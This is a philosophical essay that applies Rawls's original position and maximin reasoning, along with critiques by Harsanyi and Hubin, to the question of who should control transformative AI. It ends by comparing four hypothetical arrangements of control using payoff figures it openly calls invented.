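# Maximin reasoning in the original position about who controls transformative AI

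## The original position and transformative AI

The original position is an imagined situation in which people choose the principles of justice for their society before any of them knows what place they will have in it. John Rawls (1999) used it in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, to work out which ground rules free and equal people would accept. He thought they would choose cautiously, comparing the options by their worst possible outcomes (the maximin rule), and would put equal liberties ahead of gains in total wealth.

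Rawls died in 2002 and did not write about artificial intelligence. But his question also applies to a choice that societies may have to make fairly soon about who should control AI systems powerful enough to remake an economy. No published work appears to apply his full argument to that choice, so the argument here is reconstructed from Rawls, his critics and more recent writing on power over AI.

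### Why Rawls takes knowledge away

Agreements between people who know their own situation tend to reward whoever can hold out longest. Rawls illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which two musicians must divide the evenings on which they play. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has the better threat, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care at all whether Luke was playing, the same method would let him play whenever he liked. This result is clearly wrong, and Rawls attributes it to the lack of a morally acceptable starting point for the bargaining.

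The original position is meant to be a fair situation in which people agree on principles. Rawls reasons that if the situation is fair, so are the principles that come out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares this with John Locke's social contract, in which the contractors know their own wealth, sex and race. Rich men among them can hold out for a constitution that gives political rights only to men of property, and the others would most likely agree because they want the benefits of a state. People who didn't know whether they were men of property could not press for such terms.

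Rawls offered the agreement in the original position as a thought experiment for finding out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to. Anyone can carry it out at any time by arguing only from the information its rules allow. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical agreements bind no one. That is true, but Rawls did not intend this one to create new obligations.

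### What the parties know

Rawls calls the people in the original position the parties, and the limit on their knowledge the veil of ignorance. The parties do not know their class or social status, their intelligence or strength, what they think makes a life worth living, or even how they feel about risk. They also do not know which generation they belong to, or what level of wealth and culture their society has reached.

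The parties keep their general knowledge of politics, markets, psychology and the natural sciences. Facts about AI are a little hard to classify as general or particular. The possibility of machines that can do most human work, and the effects such machines would have on wages or armies, seem to be general knowledge. Which company or country is ahead is a particular fact, and so is whether the parties' own society has built such machines yet. On this reading, the parties have to decide who may control the technology without knowing whether they will live before it arrives, while it is arriving or long afterwards.

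The parties also know that their society is in what Rawls, following David Hume, calls the circumstances of justice. Resources are scarce enough for people to make competing claims on them, but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down. People are also similar enough in physical and mental ability that "no one among them can dominate the rest"; others acting together can always block one person's plans. But others might be unable to block someone with sole control of very capable AI, and then one of the background conditions of Rawls's theory would fail. One could conclude that the theory does not apply to such a world, but it is probably more natural to conclude that parties who choose before anyone holds that kind of power have a reason to keep the condition true.

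### How they choose and what they want

The parties choose from a short list of conceptions of justice that Rawls provides, mostly old ones such as utilitarianism. They compare these in pairs until all agree on one. What a list about AI would contain is a separate problem. Unanimity is less demanding than it sounds, because the veil leaves everyone with the same information and motives. An argument that persuades one of them therefore persuades them all, and nobody has anything to bargain with.

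The agreement is also permanent. "There is no second chance", Rawls writes, and he concludes that the parties must not accept terms they could not keep in good faith if they turned out to be among the losers. One of his formal limits on the principles is generality, which means that a principle may not contain proper names. This rules out giving the most capable systems to a named company, but it allows the rule "whoever builds them first may direct them", which the parties could reject only on its merits.

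The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the parties to trustees. Each tries to get the best terms for the person he or she represents and takes no interest in how the others fare. Rawls adds that they feel no envy. So they cannot object to someone owning powerful AI merely because the owner would be enormously rich. Their objection must be that the owner's position could harm the people they represent.

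The points in this game are primary goods, the things that any citizen needs whatever his or her aims are. *Primary goods, social* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge lexicon of Rawls's thought, gives his list:

- the basic liberties, among them freedom of thought, conscience and association, and the political liberties
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation, with a range of opportunities to choose from
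- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility, especially in the main political and economic institutions
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that let people feel that they count and that their plans are worth pursuing

Income and wealth are only one of Rawls's five kinds of primary goods. Control over a technology on which the whole economy runs seems to belong under the third, the powers of offices and positions of responsibility, because whoever has that control holds something very like a high office, even if nobody calls it that.

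### The two principles and their order

Rawls argued that the parties would pick two principles from their list. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone can enjoy together. The liberties he specifies include the right to vote and stand for office, freedom of speech and assembly, freedom of conscience and thought, the right to hold personal property, protection from arbitrary arrest, and freedom from assault and psychological oppression.

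The second principle sets two conditions on social and economic inequalities. One, the difference principle, requires them to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, so far as fair saving for later generations allows. The other requires them to attach to offices and positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with similar talent and motivation should have similar prospects whatever class they were born into.

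These requirements come in a strict order of priority. Liberty comes before everything in the second principle, and within the second principle fair opportunity comes before the difference principle. Efficiency and total advantages come last. Rawls calls the ordering lexical, as in a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only among words that share the first. Outside exceptional circumstances, the ordering forbids trading some political rights for a large economic gain, even though people might be willing to do so. A less extensive liberty is acceptable only if it strengthens the whole system of liberty that everyone shares, and an unequal liberty only if those who have less of it could accept it.

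Rawls explicitly excludes ownership of the means of production from his list of basic liberties, and he leaves open whether a just society would have private ownership of productive assets or some form of liberal socialism. The owner of a data centre therefore could not use the first principle to strike down a law that limited the owner's say over what runs there. Such a law might still be unwise or greatly reduce growth, but it would not infringe a basic liberty just by restricting that sort of property.

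### Transformative AI and control over it

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He meant AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on effects, a system can qualify while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky's longer version describes several ways to qualify. AI might be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives the transition. It might perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Or surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI might become advanced enough to drive the transition directly.

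Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI more strictly and in more economic terms, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans without human help. Writing in September 2026, they judged that this transformation had not yet happened. The looser definition is better for a question about control because it covers a government that acquires inescapable surveillance while most people still have jobs. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

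Control over AI is the power to decide what the most capable systems are built for, what they do and who may use them. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) distinguishes "power to" from "power over". "Power to" is the ability to get things done, and a society can distribute it much as it distributes income. "Power over" is a relation in which one person can get another to do what they would not otherwise do. Lazar measures it by its degree (how much one can do to the other), its scope (how much of the other's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). Mild forms of power over people already exist. Lazar argues that when a company sets its chatbot to refuse certain requests, it is partly making the product safe and partly governing the people who use it.

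People can have equal incomes even when one person controls all transformative AI. Suppose that a single owner directs every transformative system in the world and pays everybody an equal, perhaps generous, dividend from the earnings. The owner still decides whether to use the systems to look for cures or to watch dissidents, who else may use them, and whether to pay the dividend next year. A person who offends the owner may lose the dividend and have no way of getting it back. By Lazar's measures, the owner's power over others is close to its maximum. Of the primary goods, income is equal for now, and all the others depend on the owner's goodwill.

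In the preface to his revised edition, Rawls drew a related distinction between a welfare state and a property-owning democracy. A welfare state redistributes income at the end of each period to those who have fallen behind, and it may leave large inherited fortunes and their political influence in place. A property-owning democracy spreads the ownership of productive assets from the start, so that a small part of society cannot control the economy and, through it, politics. Growiec and colleagues survey a similar pair of policies, a universal basic income and a universal basic capital that gives people a stake in the machines themselves. The second comes closer to sharing control, though it need not achieve it, since people with only a few shares in a large company have little say in how it is run. Their framework measures endowments and incomes throughout, and they note that for inequality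 within a country, it makes no difference whether foreign owners or autonomous AI systems take the gains. That is correct for the distribution of income, but the difference could matter a great deal to the people who have to live under one or the other.

At the end of 2026, a few companies direct the most capable AI systems. Growiec and colleagues describe a world market dominated by "a handful of top players", because training a leading model costs so much and a finished model can spread almost at once to all available hardware. Ownership is also concentrated. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, they report scores for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, with ownership of technology start-ups even more concentrated. Governments have a different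 kind of control, since they can restrict what these companies release, sell or export. The parties in the original position would know none of this about their own society. They would know only that a small group can end up controlling the technology, and that they are unlikely to belong to that group if it is small enough.

Rawls thought it reasonable to choose the option with the best worst outcome only when, roughly, the parties cannot estimate the probabilities, the cautious choice secures enough for everyone, and every other choice could end in something unacceptable. Do these three conditions hold when the choice is about who controls transformative AI? And would the parties prefer dispersed control, under which no person or small group can use the systems against everyone else without being stopped, to the arrangement with the highest expected wealth?

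## The maximin rule and its three conditions

A person who follows the maximin rule compares each option's worst possible outcome and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The name is short for *maximum minimorum*, the greatest of the smallest. The better outcomes and the probability of any outcome don't affect the choice. Rawls suggests that when the options are societies, following the rule amounts to choosing the society a person would want if their enemy were going to assign their place in it. He doesn't want the parties to believe in such an enemy, because they should not reason from false premises, so they need some other reason to be this cautious.

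### Rawls's table

Rawls illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. Someone must pick one of three decisions without knowing which of three circumstances is the actual one, and the choice doesn't affect which one it is.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

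Some copies of the book have −5 in the bottom row. This must be a slip, since Rawls says the worst outcome of d3 is a gain of five hundred dollars, and *Minimizing Maximin* (Hubin 1980) reprints the figure as 5. The worst outcomes are therefore a loss of $700 for d1, a loss of $800 for d2 and a gain of $500 for d3, so the maximin choice is d3.

The table is a slightly poor illustration of maximin because two rival rules also lead to d3. One is to maximize expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. If the three circumstances are equally likely, d1 and d2 are each worth about $433 and d3 about $633. The other is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what one gets and the most one could have got in the actual circumstance. The largest possible regret is $1,200 with d1, $1,300 with d2 and $600 with d3.

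The rules lead to different choices once the probabilities change. Suppose circumstance 1 has one chance in ten and the other two are equally likely. Then d1 is worth $830 on average, d2 $865 and d3 $680, so a person who maximizes expected value switches to d2. A person who follows maximin stays with d3, and would do so even if circumstance 1 had one chance in a million.

Rawls raises a harder case. One option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, the first yields 0 or 1,000 and the second yields 0.001 or 1. Maximin requires the second option because its worst outcome is better by 0.001. Minimizing regret favors the first, as does maximizing expected value at even odds. Rawls agrees that following maximin would be irrational for a large enough *n*. He answers that choices between basic institutions do not take this form, because the facts about how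 societies work rule out such extreme combinations.

Maximin is also distinct from the difference principle, though many readers have confused the two. Maximin is a rule for one chooser who does not know what will happen. The difference principle compares the positions of different people, and a legislature that knew everyone's income could still apply it. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, treated the difference principle as what the parties get by applying maximin to their own prospects. He objected that it would give the only dose of an antibiotic to a patient dying of cancer rather than to one who is otherwise healthy, because the cancer patient is worse off. But Rawls meant the difference principle for basic institutions, not single doses of medicine, and the example involves no uncertainty. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as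 Fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, calls the resemblance between the two principles misleading and his earlier failure to explain this a serious fault.

### The three conditions

Rawls thinks maximin is usually a bad rule. He lists three features of a situation that can make it a sensible one, and credits them to the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965). In the order and mostly the words of *A Theory of Justice*, they are:

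1. Since the rule ignores probabilities, "there must be some reason for sharply discounting estimates of these probabilities".
2. The person choosing "cares very little, if anything, for what he might gain above the minimum" that maximin makes certain.
3. The rejected alternatives "have outcomes that one can hardly accept".

Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and Rawls says that they work best together. A terrible outcome under the other options is no reason to choose the cautious one if it could turn out nearly as badly. A comfortable minimum doesn't justify caution either if the other options are also comfortable.

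Rawls applies the conditions to a choice between his two principles of justice and the principle of average utility, under which institutions should maximize average welfare. He argues that the first condition holds because the parties, behind the veil of ignorance, can't estimate how likely any kind of society is or even list the possible kinds. He rejects Harsanyi's proposal that they count every position as equally likely. The guaranteed minimum is the situation of the least advantaged people in a society that fully satisfies the two principles. They have the same basic liberties as everyone else, fair opportunities and enough income to make use of both. Rawls considers this minimum highly satisfactory.

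The third condition depends on what the principle of average utility might permit. In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls mentions slavery and serfdom, but in the later book he thinks much less is enough to meet the condition. A large majority might gain something from limits on the political rights and religious freedom of a small, weak minority, and if the gains added up to more than the losses, the principle would allow the limits or even require them.

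Rawls's main example is liberty of conscience. Suppose that nearly everyone in a society shares one faith and would be happier if the few dissenters could not worship in public. The parties don't know whether they represent the majority or the dissenters. Choosing average utility over equal liberty could make the people they represent happier, but it risks those people's freedom to practice their religion. Rawls says that parties who took this gamble would show that they did not understand religious or moral conviction, since people who have such convictions regard them as non-negotiable.

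Rawls admits that this remark is not an argument, and that it leads to an apparent impasse with anyone who believes that enough of one good can make up for the loss of any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a nihilist, with no convictions to protect, might be born into an intolerant religious society and would want the freedom to remain a nihilist. That widens the appeal of equal liberty, but it probably would not persuade someone who thinks a large enough gain justifies a small risk of persecution.

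### A choice that no one can repeat

In everyday life people take risks because they can usually absorb a loss and choose again. The parties can't, because their agreement is permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their decision "a kind of superchoice" because it settles the background conditions for all their other choices. Even a person who loves gambling has reason to be careful, because she could end up in a society where she has nothing to gamble and no place to do it.

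The point about repetition answers an argument that Rawls traces to the economist F. Y. Edgeworth. Edgeworth thought that self-interested people would accept utility as a standard for public policy because each of them could expect to come out ahead over a long run of decisions. Rawls replies that this would be true only if the decisions were small and fairly independent, and if people moved between social positions at random and lived long enough for gains and losses to even out. He gives the example of a country that abolishes its old tariffs on imported food so that workers in new industries can eat more cheaply. The change may raise total welfare but permanently alter the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers, and most of the landowners will have no later chance to make up their losses. Choosing the basic principles for a whole society is even less like making a long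 series of small, independent decisions.

Rawls adds that the parties' descendants will have to live with the result, and that people are more reluctant to take great risks for their descendants than for themselves.

Finality mainly supports the condition that the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes. It makes a bad result last a lifetime, which is worse than the same result would be if one could escape it. Finality does not justify maximin by itself, because one can also maximize expected utility (the same calculation as before, but with payoffs measured by their worth to the person) in a choice made only once.

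### Strains of commitment

Rawls also argues from the fact that the parties are making an agreement. A gambler can take a chance while intending to do whatever he can to recover his position if he loses. Someone who makes an agreement in good faith has to accept the result, so he needs reason to believe that he will be able to. A person can therefore honestly agree to fewer things than he can rationally choose. Rawls calls the difficulty of living up to an agreement the strains of commitment, and concludes that the parties cannot agree to a principle if there is "a real possibility" that it has an outcome they will not be able to accept.

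The parties also promise to apply the principles willingly for life, in a society where everyone publicly accepts them. Under average utility, a person might have to endure a lifelong loss of freedom because it made other people better off, and still affirm the principle that made this just. Rawls doubts that people can keep such a promise. The person who lost out could not plead ignorance or surprise, since the parties knew this might happen.

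Whatever principles a society adopts, some people will find them hard to live with, including those who lose their privileges when the society becomes just. Rawls answers that these people will know they could not have kept their position anyway. He also says that if every option carried similar risks, the parties would have to disregard the strain of living with the principles. This strain counts against average utility only because the parties have another option that involves much less of it.

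Hubin objects to a related argument, that the parties should prefer maximin because it leads to stable institutions. He says that if instability is bad for the parties, the payoffs already include it, and it is unfair to count it twice. His objection would also apply to the strains of commitment if they were only another disadvantage to weigh, but Rawls uses them to limit what a person can sincerely promise, and a larger expected gain does not make a promise more sincere. The parties have no exact probabilities, but they don't need them to apply this limit. They do need to know how remote an outcome can be before it stops being a real possibility, and Rawls gives no figure for that.

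### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi's best-known objection to maximin concerns a person in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that the person can take only by flying there. Because dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, anyone who follows maximin must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi adds, one could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

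He thinks the rule's underlying fault is that it makes a person's conduct depend entirely on some unfavourable event, however unlikely that event is.

Rawls replies that he never proposed maximin as a general rule for decisions under uncertainty, and he agrees with Harsanyi that such a proposal would be irrational. The Chicago example meets only one of his three conditions, the one about unacceptable outcomes. The traveller has a good basis for estimating the chance of a crash, and her guaranteed minimum is a job she would very much like to improve on. The example does show that the condition about unacceptable outcomes is weak grounds for maximin on its own, since nearly everything people do has some possible outcome they could not accept.

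Harsanyi also makes the stronger claim that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when it yields about as much expected utility as maximizing expected utility would. When the two rules recommend policies with very different consequences, he thinks maximin's recommendation is always the unreasonable one.

In the later book Rawls comes close to accepting this. He describes maximin as a rule of thumb that helps the parties see what their fundamental interests are. He says that using it is compatible with maximizing expected utility, provided that "utility" means only a ranking of options by how well they meet those interests. He discusses a utility function of this kind, whose curve falls steeply below the guaranteed minimum and is nearly flat above it. He denies that this makes him a utilitarian, because he bases the function on what free and equal citizens need rather than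 on what people happen to want.

### Why the first condition matters less

Rawls's later book also changes the relative importance of the three conditions. The first, about probabilities, now has "a relatively minor role", partly because he wants to avoid disputes in the theory of probability. He thinks it need only hold in part if the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory and the other options have wholly intolerable outcomes. The argument therefore depends mainly on how good the minimum is and how bad the alternatives could be.

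Some figures of Hubin's help to show how this could work. He takes Rawls's table and supposes that $500 is all the chooser really needs, so that anything above it is worth very little more. The payoffs, now measured in utility and with the decisions across the top, might be these:

| Circumstance | d1 | d2 | d3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstance 1 | −7 | −8 | 5 |
| Circumstance 2 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
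| Circumstance 3 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Hubin calls d3 quasi-dominant, meaning that it does about as well as its rivals whatever happens and vastly better in at least one case. If circumstances 2 and 3 are equally likely, d3 has the highest expected value under the original dollar figures only when the chance of circumstance 1 is above about 21 percent. Under the utility figures, a chance of about 2.6 percent is enough. The chooser therefore no longer has to be completely ignorant of the probabilities, as long as she can't be confident that the bad case is very improbable.

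The first condition still matters a little. Hubin says it is reasonable to prefer a quasi-dominant option only when there is a non-negligible chance of the circumstances in which it does better. If the parties knew that average utility would never or almost never lead to religious persecution, the case for caution would be much weaker.

### When every option has an acceptable minimum

Average utility on its own is fairly easy to argue against, because it guarantees nobody anything. Rawls also considers a mixed conception, which keeps equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility above a social minimum. He accepts that the third condition fails in this comparison, because the mixed conception, like his own two principles, protects everyone from the worst possibilities, losing the basic liberties or falling into destitution.

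The maximin rule still gives an answer in this case. The difference principle is designed to make the worst-off position as good as possible, so its worst outcome will be at least as good as the mixed conception's. But the parties have lost an important reason for following the rule. Hubin illustrates the problem with another row of payoffs in primary goods: 4, 22 and 36. Maximin requires the parties to choose the row 5, 6 and 8 instead, because 5 is more than 4. If 4 is already enough to live on decently, it seems strange to give up a possible 22 or 36 to be sure of one more unit. The philosopher R. M. Hare had suggested a principle of this sort, which secures the necessary minimum for everyone and then maximizes utility.

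Rawls concedes that the guidelines of maximin "lend little support to the difference principle". When he compares that principle with the mixed conception, he relies on publicity, reciprocity and stability instead. Critics who try to refute the difference principle by refuting maximin are therefore attacking an argument that he gave up, or says he never meant to make.

### What the minimum has to be

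Hubin mainly criticizes the second condition. He thinks Rawls's argument requires three assumptions: that primary goods lose most of their value above some minimum, that the parties can be certain of reaching this minimum by following maximin, and that no other strategy would secure it.

He finds the assumption about value implausible. He argues that the chooser would care almost nothing about gains above the minimum only if each increase were worth at least as much as all later increases put together. Most Americans have more than the minimum on any sensible definition, yet they regard a $5,000 raise as significantly better than a $500 one. Rawls could set the minimum higher, at the point where people stop caring about further gains. But that point might be very high for someone whose plan of life includes winning the America's Cup, and a society with only moderate resources could not guarantee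 that much to everyone. If Rawls sets the minimum low enough for such a society to guarantee, people will still care about having more.

Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, replies to critics who say Rawls makes unrealistic assumptions about diminishing value. He argues that they have misidentified the minimum, which is not a level of primary goods and is not supplied by the difference principle. Kaufman's title resembles a phrase from Rawls, who says his own arguments help to show that the two principles are "an adequate minimum conception of justice". This suggests that the parties are looking for terms of social life that anyone could live under, with the equal liberties at their centre, rather than a sum of money.

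Rawls's texts only partly support this reading. In *A Theory of Justice* he speaks of a "minimum stipend", and in the later book the guaranteed minimum is the whole situation of the least advantaged, including their income. But as a repair of the argument, the reading answers much of Hubin's criticism. A person can care a great deal about a $5,000 raise and still refuse to risk her freedom of religion for it. Hubin also requires gains above the minimum to dwindle to almost nothing, but Rawls needs them only to be small compared with what the parties could lose below it. A society may well be able to provide everyone with freedom of conscience even if it could never provide everyone with a racing yacht.

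The defence does not answer Hubin's remaining point, that other strategies would secure the minimum equally well, and may even strengthen it. If the difference principle is not what makes the minimum satisfactory, parties who replace it with average utility above a decent floor give up nothing they insisted on. The maximin argument is strong against principles that allow basic liberties to be traded away, but it gives no reason to choose between principles that protect them. The parties can use this argument to decide who controls transformative AI only if at least one arrangement exposes people to something they could not accept and another protects them from it.

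## What the parties would be choosing between

Rawls's parties choose principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its political constitution and its main economic and social arrangements, rather than particular owners, laws or policies. His examples include competitive markets, private property in the means of production and the legal protection of freedom of thought. He starts with the basic structure because it affects people's prospects so deeply and from birth. Principles suited to it, he says, may not work for private associations, and a company that trains AI models is usually a private association. So it is not obvious that the parties should decide who controls AI.

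### Whether AI companies belong to the basic structure

In *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, Westerstrand (2025) argues that the providers of influential digital systems, including AI companies, now belong to the basic structure. One reason is the effect of these systems on people who can't choose a different one. For example, American courts have used an algorithm called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and defendants can't ask for another.

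A second ground is that power over people's lives has moved to companies. When ProPublica found that the COMPAS algorithm tended to overestimate the risk of reoffending for black defendants and underestimate it for white ones, the company that made it replied that it was fair by another measure. The company had in effect decided what fairness would mean in court.

Westerstrand also doubts that regulation alone can fix this. The combined effects of complex systems often become clear only after people start using them, and the companies lobby hard over the rules.

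The opposing view, the coercive account, is that only institutions with legal power to coerce belong to the basic structure. Westerstrand cites Singer, who argued in 2015 that including corporations would conflict with the freedom of association Rawls wanted to protect, and that the state should regulate them from above instead. Westerstrand replies that Rawls includes the family, which has no power to make laws, and says that Rawls also includes religious institutions.

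The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees that religion is basic in Rawls's sense. Religion can influence a life as deeply as anything, but many societies manage without it. On this reading, a basic institution must be both influential and necessary for social cooperation. Most of Westerstrand's examples, such as social media platforms and risk-scoring software, would probably fail that test, since societies did without them until recently. Transformative AI could pass it, because if most production, administration and defence ran on a few systems, a society could hardly do without rules about who directs them, just as it can't do without rules of property.

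The choice about control may not depend on this dispute. In *Political Liberalism*, a later book that Westerstrand quotes, Rawls counts the legally recognized forms of property and the organization of the economy as parts of the basic structure. Rules about who may control AI seem to fall under both. Singer also wants public institutions to set the rules for companies, so he could accept that the parties may choose principles for such rules. He would deny only that companies themselves must pursue social justice.

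Gabriel (2022), a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. He describes the basic structure as a set of systems in which people and technology interact. He points out that many individually fair transactions can add up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing, and that Rawls wants institutions to correct for this. Algorithms used to decide on loans, insurance and welfare now influence how well institutions do so.

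Gabriel also takes up the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that citizens should have a say over any technology whose impact is great enough. Without that say, Gabriel writes, they "would cede too much control over the future to private actors". This supports a right to be consulted, which is much less than a share of control.

### Four stages of choice

Even if control over AI is a proper subject for the parties, they would not settle it in detail. Rawls divides the work into four stages, an idea he takes from the United States Constitution and its history, and lifts the veil of ignorance a little at each:

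1. In the original position, the parties choose principles of justice, with only their general knowledge to go on.
2. At a constitutional convention, delegates design the powers of government and the basic rights of citizens. They know their society's resources, economic level and political culture, but still nothing about themselves. Equal liberty is their main standard.
3. In the legislature, representatives judge laws and economic policies, mainly by fair opportunity and the difference principle. They can use all the general facts about their economy and society.
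4. Judges and officials apply the rules to particular cases, and citizens follow them. Everyone now knows everything.

A licensing scheme for large AI models would belong to the third stage. A rule that no single body may direct all the most capable systems looks more like a constitutional provision. The delegates considering it would know whether their society had such systems or was close to building them.

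The parties in the original position could not adopt a principle specifically for AI. Rawls excludes from their list any conception of justice that applies only in certain conditions or at a certain stage of culture, because some deeper principle must explain why the conditions matter. "Divide control if transformative AI exists, and otherwise do as you like" is such a conception. The parties could adopt a general principle about power or wealth, and people at the later stages of Rawls's four-stage sequence could work out what it requires once they know what technology they have.

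Leaving the whole question to the constitutional convention would not show whether maximin reasoning counts against concentrated control, because the delegates have to respect the principles already chosen. If these are Rawls's two principles, the delegates must protect the equal liberties and cannot even consider an arrangement that leaves everyone's liberties to the goodwill of one owner. Maximin would play no part in ruling it out. The question therefore has to be asked in the original position, where the parties might still adopt the expected-wealth principle, which favours whichever arrangement gives the highest average wealth, weighted by probability.

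The parties would compare principles by the arrangements for controlling transformative AI that each could lead to, much as Rawls judged average utility by the kinds of society it might permit.

### Taking Rawls's ideas out of their setting

Bay (2023), in *Participation, prediction, and publicity*, warns that writers on AI often borrow the veil of ignorance without the conditions Rawls attached to it. His main example is Ashrafian's proposal to have an AI agent write the social contract for a human society, since it could be designed to ignore the interests that bias human negotiators. Bay objects that the people who will live under a Rawlsian contract have to take part in making it. He concludes that writers should either build something new out of Rawls's ideas or apply the whole theory.

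The general warning is sound, though the objection to Ashrafian may be too strong. Rawls says that one person selected at random can represent the reasoning of all the parties, but it is less clear that a machine could take that person's place.

Bay also warns against applying Rawls's principles to small decisions. *Towards just AI systems*, an online essay about fairness in AI, gives an example of what can go wrong. A committee twice divides a benefit between two students. Both times, it gives each student 2 units because the unequal division on offer would not have helped whoever got less, so each ends the year with 4. The unequal divisions would have given one student 8 units (2, then 6) and the other 7 (5, then 2). Both would have been better off if the committee had considered the two decisions together. For the same reason, the parties should compare whole packages, each combining control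 over AI with whatever courts, safeguards and income guarantees accompany it.

Two of Rawls's own conditions fit the case of AI badly.

The first is that he treats society as a closed system, isolated from all others. But a country could divide control over AI at home and still be at the mercy of a foreign government or company. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares advanced AI with the internet, whose basic design still matters everywhere despite many governments' attempts to adapt it locally. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people worldwide could support. Westerstrand is more cautious and offers no model for global governance, since Rawls's theory is hard to apply globally, especially to non-democratic societies.

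The simplest repair is to count everyone within reach of the systems as a member of one society. That society would be closed, but it might have no common constitution or legislature through which to apply its principles. Rawls thought that relations between states might need different principles, reached in a somewhat different way. With this repair, the argument can at most show which arrangement would be just, not that any one country could bring it about.

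Rawls's other condition is strict compliance, which means that everyone acts justly and does their part in upholding just institutions. Many of the dangers of AI would then disappear. Nobody would use it to commit crimes, and owners would stay within any legal limits on their powers. But if the rules set no such limits, an owner could ruin the people who depended on the AI without breaking any rules.

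Rawls thinks even a just society needs enforcement. He says that people in a large community want assurance that others will keep to the agreement, and that penalties are "a normal condition of human life" even if the state rarely has to use them. He also lets the delegates at the constitutional convention know what interests people are likely to have and which political tactics they will find rational. It seems reasonable to let the parties ask how each arrangement of control would hold up if some people broke the rules, but this goes further than Rawls does when he describes a perfectly just society.

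### What Gabriel thinks the parties would choose

In an earlier paper, Gabriel asks which values AI systems should follow. He suggests that one way to answer is to imagine people behind a veil of ignorance choosing principles to regulate the technology. He thinks they would want different principles for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service and a system that helps to run schools or hospitals. But he expects that in most cases they would probably want AI to be safe from accidents and misuse, and that they would rule out actions that benefit nobody.

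Gabriel adds, "somewhat more tentatively", that the parties might want opportunities for human control. This would make AI safer and respect their freedom, since they would know that they had their own lives to lead, whatever their position. Since they would not know how rich they were, they might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In its strongest form, their principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people.

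Human control in this sense does not specify which humans have control. If one owner's systems obey every instruction, they are under human control, although nobody else has any say. Gabriel's argument from safety does not rule out this arrangement. His argument from freedom seems to count against it, because people with their own lives to lead have reason to want some control over the systems those lives depend on, and an owner's control is no substitute for their own. Gabriel does not draw this conclusion himself. He is mainly concerned with how people should design and use AI, not with how many of them should direct it.

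In the 2022 paper, Gabriel applies Rawls's principles directly. Rawls allows the list of basic liberties to vary with a society's technology, so Gabriel suggests it may now need to include protection from invasive surveillance and manipulation. He also argues that when AI becomes part of a major institution, it should do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design would. Letting companies build what they like and redistributing the proceeds afterwards would not be enough, because some harms, especially to people's self-respect, come from the way a system treats them, and money can't undo these. Living on an allowance from an unaccountable AI owner could do the same kind of harm.

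### Four arrangements of control

No list of options for this choice exists in Rawls or Gabriel, so one has to be made up. These four differ in who directs the most capable systems and in what protects everyone else:

- **A: concentrated control without guarantees.** One person or a small group decides how to use the systems, and no court, government or rival can stop them. They may share the gains generously or keep them.
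- **B: dispersed control with safeguards against misuse.** Several independent bodies share control and can block one another. Licences, monitoring and limits on dangerous uses apply to all of them. This costs a good deal of growth.
- **C: dispersed control without safeguards.** Many people have the most capable systems and may use them as they like. Growth is faster than under B, but anyone can misuse the systems, with possibly catastrophic results.
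- **D: concentrated ownership under constitutional limits and an income floor.** One company or public agency owns the systems. The constitution forbids it to use them against citizens, courts can enforce this, and everyone has a guaranteed income.

D separates ownership from full control only while its limits on the owner hold. If they fail, D becomes much the same as A.

The table shows how a person with no control over the AI might fare under each option. The figures are invented. They are in units of wealth, with losses of liberty and security treated as losses of wealth. A figure of 50 is the least that a free citizen could accept.

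| Option | Good case | Bad case | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: concentrated, no guarantees | 1,000 | 5 | 502.5 |
| B: dispersed, with safeguards | 200 | 60 | 130 |
| C: dispersed, no safeguards | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| D: concentrated ownership, with limits and an income floor | 500 | 55 if the limits hold, 5 if they fail | 277.5 if the limits hold |

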